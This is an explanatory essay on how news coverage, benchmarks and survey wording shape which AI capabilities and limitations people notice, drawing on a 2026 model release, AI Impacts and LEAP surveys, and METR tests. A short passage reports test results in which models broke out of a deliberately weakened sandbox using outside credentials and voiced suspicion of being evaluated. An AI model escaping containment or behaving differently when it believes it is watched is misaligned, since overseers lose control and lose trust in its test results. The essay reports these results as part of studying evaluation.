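# How public and expert discussion chooses which AI capabilities and limitations to name

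## What it means to name a capability or a limitation

Advanced AI systems can do far more things than any list contains, and they fail at many others, so anyone who discusses them has to choose which to name. Survey designers ask experts about some future capabilities and leave out others, companies announce the results they want people to notice, and reporters fit two or three of those results into a headline. Most people have never tested an AI system themselves, so their beliefs about the technology depend a good deal on these choices. Researchers in communication, sociology and computer science have each studied some part of this process, and a few have run experiments to test whether it changes how risky people think AI is.

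### One release and its headlines

On November 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one language model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, each with its own safeguards. Fable is open to anyone and blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists, near the top, what the model did in testing. It designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, made progress on robotics tests, helped engineers through software migrations that had been infeasible, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The list ends by mentioning "many other applications".

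Anthropic also published a system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quoted the card's account of an exercise in which experts worked on hard problems with the model's help. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the same account, Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model brought in literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

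None of six headlines about the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 led with the models' failures of judgment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentioned bug hunting and sandbox-breaking. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026), on the consumer technology site Android Authority, added the lower price. The headline of Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* continued with coding, robotics and scientific research, and the headline of Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* continued with an operating system and electronic devices. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) mentioned no capability in their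 headlines.

Six outlets are too few to represent the press, but their coverage of bug hunting is instructive. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test consists of 1,829 software vulnerabilities already published by others. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday tasks. Mediasat also reported, from a footnote, that Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations of this skill. A reporter who started from the footnote would have written a different but still accurate headline.

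The only weakness to make a headline was sandbox-breaking, and it was reported as good news. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and set more than 1,800 tasks in it, most of them impossible to solve without getting out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But further down, the same article reports that both new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

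Reporters also picked some things that were in neither list. TechCrunch, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced, pointed out that this was Anthropic's first release since an outside report on the company. According to thezvi, the evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The conditions matter because a model can have a capability that the public cannot use. Fable and Mythos, for example, share every capability of their underlying model, but when a member of the public asks Fable to write an exploit for a security flaw, an older model answers instead.

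A limitation is something an AI system fails to do or does unreliably. Often the same measurement shows both a capability and a limitation. For example, a model that rediscovers 89.6% of known vulnerabilities misses about one in ten. Some critics argue that a failure is structural, meaning that it follows from how the system is built and that more training or a larger model will not remove it. That claim needs more support than a failed test, which shows only how one system did on one occasion.

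Naming means singling out a capability or limitation in public or expert discussion so that other people refer to it, test it or worry about it. People can name things that exist, such as the bug hunting above, and things that don't exist yet. Much of the discussion of advanced AI is about things that don't exist yet, and a good part of it concerns transformative AI, which is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the consequences but not the skills that would bring them about. Two people can agree that transformative AI is coming while one is thinking of automated research and the other of cheap robots. The definition also leaves room for dispute about whether transformative AI has already begun. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, an October 2026 paper by the sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis with Brynjolfsson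 and Evans, describes humanity as entering "the era of transformative AI".

### Wishful mnemonics

AI researchers have worried that names overstate what programs can do since about the time of the field's first large programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked his colleagues for this in a short and rather funny paper, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He complained that programmers were labelling parts of their programs with the mental powers they hoped those parts would have. His example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The computer would run the same instructions under any other label, but this one leads both readers and the researcher to think that the program understands something. McDermott thought the researcher was the most likely to be misled. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the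 loop "G0034", then seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell extended the complaint about the names of programs to the names of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers had given benchmarks titles such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a system scored above the human baseline on one of these, news reports repeated the skill named in the title, and people read that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The systems had scored higher on particular sets of questions. The titles implied that this amounted to reading, which had yet to be shown.

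The latest restatement is by Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender, in a February 2026 article in the journal *First Monday* on "de-anthropomorphizing" AI. Anthropomorphic language is wording that ascribes human traits, such as thinking or wanting, to a machine. The three went through scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts and sorted what they found into eight categories, which Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, sets out:

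- the system as a thinker ("learning", "believing")
- products of thought, among them "skills", "bias" and "capabilities"
- emotion ("struggling")
- communication ("answering", "explaining")
- agency ("helping")
- human roles ("tutor", "assistant")
- names and pronouns
- biological metaphors ("seeing", "consuming" information)

They see four risks in such wording: people trust the system with tasks it was never meant for, they infer from one good performance that it will do well elsewhere, they lose sight of who is accountable for bad output, and some groups suffer more from these problems than others. They propose substitutes for many of the phrases, such as "image labeling" for "image recognition" and "probabilistic automation" for "artificial intelligence".

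Bender and Inie include "capability" in their list of words to avoid. Their companion essay, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), recommends describing "functionalities" that serve people's purposes, and saying what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". Part of this advice is sound whatever one thinks of machine minds, because it makes a writer say who used the system and for what. But Bender and Inie go further than McDermott, an earlier critic, who held a researcher guilty of begging the question "until proven innocent" and so allowed that evidence could justify the researcher's choice of word. They write that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, which means no test result could justify calling it that. Their quarrel with the companies is about vocabulary, and a reader who takes it for a finding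 about what the systems can do will be misled into underestimating them.

Names that play down a capability can also assume what has yet to be shown. AI has solved open problems in black hole physics, which someone who knew it only as "probabilistic automation" would hardly expect. McDermott's remedy works equally well here, which is to use a dull label, state the task and the conditions, and report how often the system succeeded.

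How much harm human-sounding words do is a separate, empirical question. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found no substantial effect on readers' views in an experiment with 815 participants, though a single sitting can't rule out an effect that builds slowly.

### Framing and agenda setting

The idea of wishful mnemonics concerns individual words. Social scientists have two ideas, which often appear together, about what a whole discussion emphasizes.

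The idea of framing comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Frame Analysis* appeared in 1974. Goffman described frames as schemas of interpretation that people use to work out what is going on in a situation and what to do about it. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman adapted the idea for studying texts. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy.

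An example that Anthis and colleagues take from the sociology of organisations shows how naming something separately can change how people see it. For years, the term "resource recovery" covered both recycling and burning rubbish. Recycling advocates got people to say "resource recovery and recycling" instead. Neither process had changed, but the advantages of recycling were now easier to see, and the industry expanded rapidly. Sociologists call this kind of struggle a framing contest. Each side puts forward its own frame, attacks the standing of the others, and succeeds to the extent that its frame fits what other people already care about.

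The idea of agenda setting comes from a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much attention the news outlets serving those voters gave to each issue. The two rankings nearly matched. McCombs and Shaw took this as evidence that the media influence which subjects people think about, even where they don't change people's opinions on those subjects. The match alone doesn't prove this, since editors may also follow their readers' interests. Researchers now apply the idea to AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) start from the premise that the news shapes which AI risks the public regards as important, and they allow that outlets can cover different risks or take different positions on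 the same one.

Agenda-setting is roughly the choice of subject, and framing is the choice of how to present it. An editor who puts sandbox-breaking in a headline sets an agenda, because readers now have the subject in mind. The editor then frames it by choosing how to describe it. "Down from 39% to 3.1% in two versions" and "more than fifty escapes in a single round of tests" both follow from Anthropic's figures, but they leave rather different impressions. The distinction also depends on how broad the subject is. If the subject is AI as a whole, mentioning sandbox-breaking at all is a way of framing AI. Studies of the news sometimes use different terms for nearly the same act, so it helps to check what they counted.

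In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published an early long-term analysis of AI coverage, tracking keywords and mood in thirty years of *New York Times* articles. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, they found that fear of losing control of AI had grown, and so had hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. The study covers only one newspaper, with an educated readership, but it shows that alarm and enthusiasm can rise together, which a single score for positive or negative coverage would hide.

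Some of the material for both moods comes from fiction, which named the powers of thinking machines decades before there were any machines to test. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces thinking machines back to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and argues that this literature shapes what the public imagines.

### Whether it is real, and why anyone mentioned it

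When someone names a capability, a reader can ask whether the system has it and why that capability was named instead of another. People often confuse these two questions, usually in one of two ways.

The first mistake is to treat a motive as a refutation. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 for security work and benefits when people hear that it finds bugs, but this has no bearing on whether it finds them. The evidence on this includes the 1,829 vulnerabilities, the footnote about the other evaluations, and accounts from people outside the company. Help Net Security quoted Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that the model had roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery figures in scans of the Firefox browser. Likewise, a failure may be real even if the writer describing it is known for scepticism about AI and has reason to dwell on it.

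Reporters don't mention a capability just because it is real. They mentioned Mythos 5.2's bug hunting, which is real. But Mythos 5.2 also yielded a method that accurately modelled 28 of 34 protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy, and that equally real result appeared in none of the six headlines. A better explanation would consider what each outlet's readers care about, such as bugs for a security publication or price for a phone site, though nobody has tested that for this release.

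Finding out whether a capability is real and explaining why people named it require different evidence. To find out whether it is real, someone has to run the system, preferably someone with no financial interest in the result. To explain why people named it, a researcher needs to know what else they could have named. A system card partly provides that list for a single release. No such list exists for the future capabilities of AI, so a researcher who wants to show that a danger gets too much or too little attention has to specify what they are comparing it with.

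### The stages of selection

Selection happens at several points, and what people choose at one of them becomes material for the next.

1. Questions and definitions: survey designers take a loose idea, such as machines as able as people, and turn it into a worded milestone to which experts can attach a date or a probability.
2. Tests: researchers take a skill they would like to measure and produce a set of tasks, a scoring rule and a score for each system.
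3. Official lists: governments and companies take a wide field of conceivable harms and produce a short list of dangers that somebody has to track.
4. The people who speak: executives, researchers and critics take test results, along with their own expectations and interests, and produce public claims about what AI can do, will do or never will.
5. News and social media: editors, reporters and users take those claims, far too many to pass on, and produce the few stories that most people see.
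6. Audiences: readers and viewers take in the stories and come away with beliefs and worries, which they report to pollsters and act on as customers and voters.

Names also move backwards through these stages. Pollsters ask about the dangers that were in the news, and legislators respond to the polls. Names can skip stages too. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* gives an example in which "question answering" went from the title of a benchmark into a headline about a model that outperformed humans at it.

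## How the wording of a question changes what people forecast

Most people who read that experts expect human-level AI by a certain year never see the question those experts answered. A survey designer has to decide what the machine must do, how well, at what price and compared with which humans. The designer must also choose whether a machine counts once it is possible or only once people use it, and who will judge whether the forecast event has happened. Two designers can make different, sensible choices and get forecasts decades apart. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, found such a difference within its own survey.

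### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues wrote two milestones of their own for the surveys instead of asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

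Machines reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when, unaided, they can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They reach full automation of labor (FAOL) when, unaided, they could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

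Respondents got one of the two questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold similar opinions about AI, and any large difference between their answers should come from the questions.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not match any respondent's own 50% year. For example, if half the respondents think the chance by 2047 is 90% and the other half think it is 10%, the average is 50% and the reported year is 2047.

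| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The direction of the gap is as odd as its size. If an occupation consists of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents in all three surveys put FAOL decades later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the year ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by several times as much as either.

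### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it. They suggest several possible explanations, which the survey's other answers help to evaluate.

Perhaps respondents don't think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. "Task" may suggest something short and well specified, such as translating a page, while a job also includes vague responsibilities that nobody writes down. Machines could then do every task, in this narrow sense, long before they could do every job. Or respondents may have thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work, though there is some evidence against this. The survey's 39 example tasks included folding laundry and wiring a new house. And when the FAOL group named occupations likely to be among the last to be automated, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics and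 77 under the sciences, while no category of manual trades made the top five.

Another possibility is that people answered the FAOL question about adoption, despite the instruction. The phrase "full automation of labor" does suggest a change in the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds more like a laboratory result. But if so, the FAOL group was forecasting some seventy years in which employers would keep hiring people even though machines could do any job better and more cheaply. Some respondents may believe that, but it is hard to imagine that the average respondent does.

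The examples respondents considered before the question may matter more. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Those who forecast HLMI had first considered four tasks from the list of 39. Respondents as a whole expected most of the 39 tasks to be automated within ten years, and surgeons and AI researchers later than any of them. Someone who has just pictured a machine surgeon will probably imagine "all occupations" as a harder target than someone who has just pictured a machine folding shirts. The four tasks were also drawn at random, so the data could be used to test this directly by checking whether people who drew harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

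The last possible explanation is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", while the FAOL group could allow for wars, pandemics and bans. Suppose the two milestones are the same and that, without disruption, machines have an 80% chance of reaching them by 2116. To lower that to the 50% in the FAOL forecast, respondents would need to put the chance of a disruption that stops AI for good at 37.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Very few people start a survey on AI believing the chance is that high. The median respondent in the same survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar at 5%.

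The examples and the narrow reading of "task" fit the evidence best, and they would reinforce each other, but neither has been shown to be the cause. The FAOL date may also not be very precise. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. At the 10% level, the two milestones were only ten years apart in 2023 (2027 and 2037), so most of the gap comes from the far end of the curves. Half the respondents answered only for fixed years, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so any date in the next century is an extrapolation from their answers. The fitted curves also eventually reach 100%, so they can't represent the view that the milestone will never be reached.

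Asking about fixed years also changed the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked the other half when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents who gave probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those who gave years put it 17 years away. The earlier surveys had shown a similar gap of around 20 years. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI, so a dispute about the meaning of "task" can't explain the difference. Respondents asked about 50 years may take that number as a hint about the sensible range, though the survey can't show that this is the reason. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and give the two equal weight.

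People who cite the survey mostly give only the HLMI date and say that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047. The other question gave 2116, which would be equally faithful to report. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers to both questions and gets 2073. That may be the fairest single number, but respondents evidently understood the two questions differently. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led all four, described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

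### LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid single thresholds in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, alongside members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the first survey, in 2025, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Like the AI Impacts surveys, it asked about what AI could do, not how widely people used it. A capability counted if at least one system had it, was as reliable as a professional and cost no more than a professional's salary.

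In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student, resolves most customer complaints and makes songs that listeners don't rank below a major label's. Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

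Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the slow scenario was too fast, since she read it as describing AGI or something close to it. Respondents who expected AI to stagnate or improve only modestly had no option that matched their view, and she thought the options would bias everyone's answers towards faster progress by suggesting what a cautious forecast looked like. In her best example, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whom she regards as optimists about AI, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, a year and a half after the date set for the slow scenario.

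Her own forecast has held up poorly outside robotics. She put the chance that AI would reach the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Anthropic's newest model has since solved two problems in black hole physics, which is already more than the slow scenario allows in research. The question was still flawed, though, because a respondent in 2025 who expected stagnation had to choose a scenario that described considerable progress.

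Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that matched "best", so a world with less progress than the slow scenario still belonged under "slow". Murphy thought the panel could understand this. Adding scenarios would have lengthened the survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other LEAP questions covered the extremes. Murphy also mentioned that some people, contrary to Bouchard, thought the slow scenario had already come true, which suggests that no wording would have seemed a neutral lower bound to everyone. But Murphy agreed that the institute should have kept the words "best matching" when it presented the results, and promised to add them.

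Another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, found the answers reassuring. The average expert gave the slow scenario only 28%, so he argued that respondents can't have considered it an extremely high bar. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question. Had the figure for "slow" been high, it could have been defended too, by saying that respondents had seen past the wording. She pointed to the AI Impacts surveys, where Grace and colleagues would never have learned how much later the date for occupations would be if they had asked only about tasks. She is right about this, and the remedy is to give different versions to random halves of the panel, as AI Impacts did. Murphy said that LEAP was including such tests.

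### Why a share of votes is not a probability

A second problem, separate from the scenarios, was how the institute reported the result. It said the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but respondents had estimated the percentage of LEAP panellists who, at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid" as the best match.

The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to choose an answer is different from the forecaster's confidence in that estimate. If one forecaster is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another is 99% sure of it, both write 30%, and their answers don't show the 48-point difference in confidence.

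Nor does the answer reveal how likely the forecaster thinks the scenario is. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the reasons, and a simplified version of the argument goes like this. Call the forecaster's probability of rapid progress *p*. If progress is rapid, the forecaster expects a share *a* of the panel to say so. If it isn't, some panellists will say "rapid" anyway; call that share *b*. The average share of votes for "rapid" is then

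*s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Someone with *p* = 23%, *a* = 90% and *b* = 20% expects an average share of 36%. Because the institute scores forecasts by squared error, 36% is also their best answer. Under absolute error, their best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely of the two outcomes, so neither scoring rule makes *p* the best answer.

Working out a respondent's probability of rapid progress (*p*) from their forecast of the vote share requires knowing both the share they expect if progress is rapid (*a*) and the share they expect if it is not (*b*). If a respondent forecasts 23%, *p* is about 4% when *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, but about 28% when *a* = 70% and *b* = 5%. The forecast is sure to equal *p* only when the respondent expects the panel to be unanimous and always right. LEAP had not asked for *a* or *b*, so nobody can recover *p* from the published figures.

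The institute asked indirectly because people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. A direct forecast of rapid progress could then never be marked right or wrong, whereas anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but wanted the institute to also ask for the probability directly and compare the answers.

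The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its public announcement of the panel. Karger considered the effect on the report small, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that a fault in one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. But the correction can't fix answers from respondents who misread the scenario question, which ran to three and a half pages with no reminder at the end of what it was about. At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later said that he had misread it. The 23% average may therefore mix predicted vote shares with probabilities that the scenario would occur, in unknown proportion.

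### Definitions of AGI in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel is again the judge, and AGI arrives when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists.

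The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so it is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who holds all the median views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts the even-odds year probably in the later 2050s. The wording of the milestone also varies slightly. In a footnote, the institute describes it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

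LEAP's milestone looks easier than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows for some tasks that AI can't do, and lets the machine cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI requires the machine to be cheaper. Yet in 2026 LEAP's experts forecast a later date for their milestone than the AI Impacts respondents had forecast for HLMI in 2023. The panels had different people, and LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority recognise it. These results can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the later date.

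The same wave included a question about AI's consequences instead of its skills. Panellists placed AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040, alongside agriculture, and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, alongside the rise of humans, for a combined 35% chance of something close to transformative AI. The median answers to the AGI question imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80%). The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could remake society without first meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

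Much earlier dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds that SAR would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic.

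The group defines SAR by a hypothetical staffing decision, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. Its programming milestone, the Automated Coder, is similar. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One laboratory could pass either milestone privately, but LEAP's AGI has to be on the market and good at law, accounting and every other kind of desk work, and a few hundred people have to agree that it meets these conditions.

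SAR and LEAP's AGI are therefore different events, and a forecaster could consistently expect the first in 2027 and the second much later. Wording alone does not explain the gap between the forecasts for TED-AI and LEAP's AGI. TED-AI means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. That is at least as demanding as LEAP's standard of performance, so the wording alone would suggest a later date for TED-AI. Yet Lifland and colleagues give it about even odds of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts gave their AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

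Part of the difference is timing, since LEAP's panellists answered half a year before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues also set aside any deliberate slowdown, while LEAP's experts had to allow for slowdowns, the wait before a product goes on sale and the time it takes to persuade a majority. These differences could explain a gap of some years, but hardly one of a decade or more. The rest is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Forecasters impressed by the same report also disagree, though by much less. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

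People can share a definition and still imagine different things. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) discusses a project that brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views of the danger from AI. The worried group put the risk at 25% by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.1%. Yet the groups gave similar estimates, 88% and 90% respectively, of the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Karger suggested that the two groups might have quite different ideas of how advanced AI would be when it met that description.

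### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of wording in this field is unrelated to definitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. It published the original report, *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*, in July 2023. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

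The institute also surveyed 912 members of the public, all college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, or one in 20. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first showed them the odds of ten familiar events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median became 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

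The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples shown with it. People who have just read the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president have several tiny numbers to choose from, while those asked for a percentage are likely to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100. To separate the two effects, the institute would have to show the same rare events as percentages, or ask for odds after giving only everyday examples such as rolling a die. The result also doesn't show which format better captures what people believe, since either could have skewed their answers.

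Bouchard cited this survey as proof that the wording of LEAP's questions might matter a great deal. Murphy replied that Bouchard was confusing the problem of how a question describes its subject with the problem of measuring very small probabilities, which people rarely use and have little feeling for. This objection has some merit, because nobody has a settled opinion that separates one in a million from one in a hundred million, whereas respondents to LEAP's scenario question were dividing 100% among three options. Their answers could shift by a factor of 750,000 only if they put almost nothing on one of the three. Karger admitted in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

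The reply doesn't settle how to interpret the most commonly quoted extinction figures. AI researchers' median of 5% comes from ordinary probability questions, so it could suffer from the same weakness. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it does. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and is unlikely to choose 5. Many respondents entered 10% or more, and they are unlikely to have meant a minuscule number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't, although they had presumably had more time to compare AI with other rare disasters. Grace also says she knows of only one study that has found the effect.

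Grace's first two points are evidence against the idea that researchers meant one in a million and wrote 5%. They are weaker evidence against the suspicion that many had no particular number in mind and took one from the scale in front of them. She reports that three versions of the extinction question produced medians of 5% or 10%, but those versions differed in the cause of extinction and the time limit, and respondents did not fill in odds in any of them.

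Experts' forecasts may well change less than the public's, because many experts had views on extinction before anybody surveyed them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The institute tested an answer box marked "1 in X" only on the public, so its effect on specialists and superforecasters is still unknown.

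## How tests make some capabilities visible

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic described its new model's failures of judgment, but none of the six headlines discussed earlier mentioned them. Eleven days later METR, the evaluator that had studied the pace of research at Anthropic, published tests that scored judgment. Later that month, Newsroom America published *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), whose headline ends "but Lag on Judgment".

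Two stories aren't enough to show that the score made the difference, but a score is easier to share than a phrase like "subtle yet pervasive". A reporter can compare a score with last year's, a company can put it at the top of an announcement, and a forecaster can predict next year's.

Before a capability has a score, someone has to choose tasks, decide how to mark them, publish the results and summarize them in a number or a chart.

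### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR runs a model six times on each of its tasks, or about 1,000 runs per model. Paying experts to mark that much work would be slow and expensive, so METR mostly uses tasks that a program can mark. A program can check whether code works or an equation has been solved, but it can't easily check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

Skills that are easy to grade are also easier to train. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the developer needs a quick way to recognise success. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. If so, someone who follows only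 the scores will overestimate how fast AI is improving in general, even if every score is accurate.

How a test is scored also affects the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it against fixed criteria.

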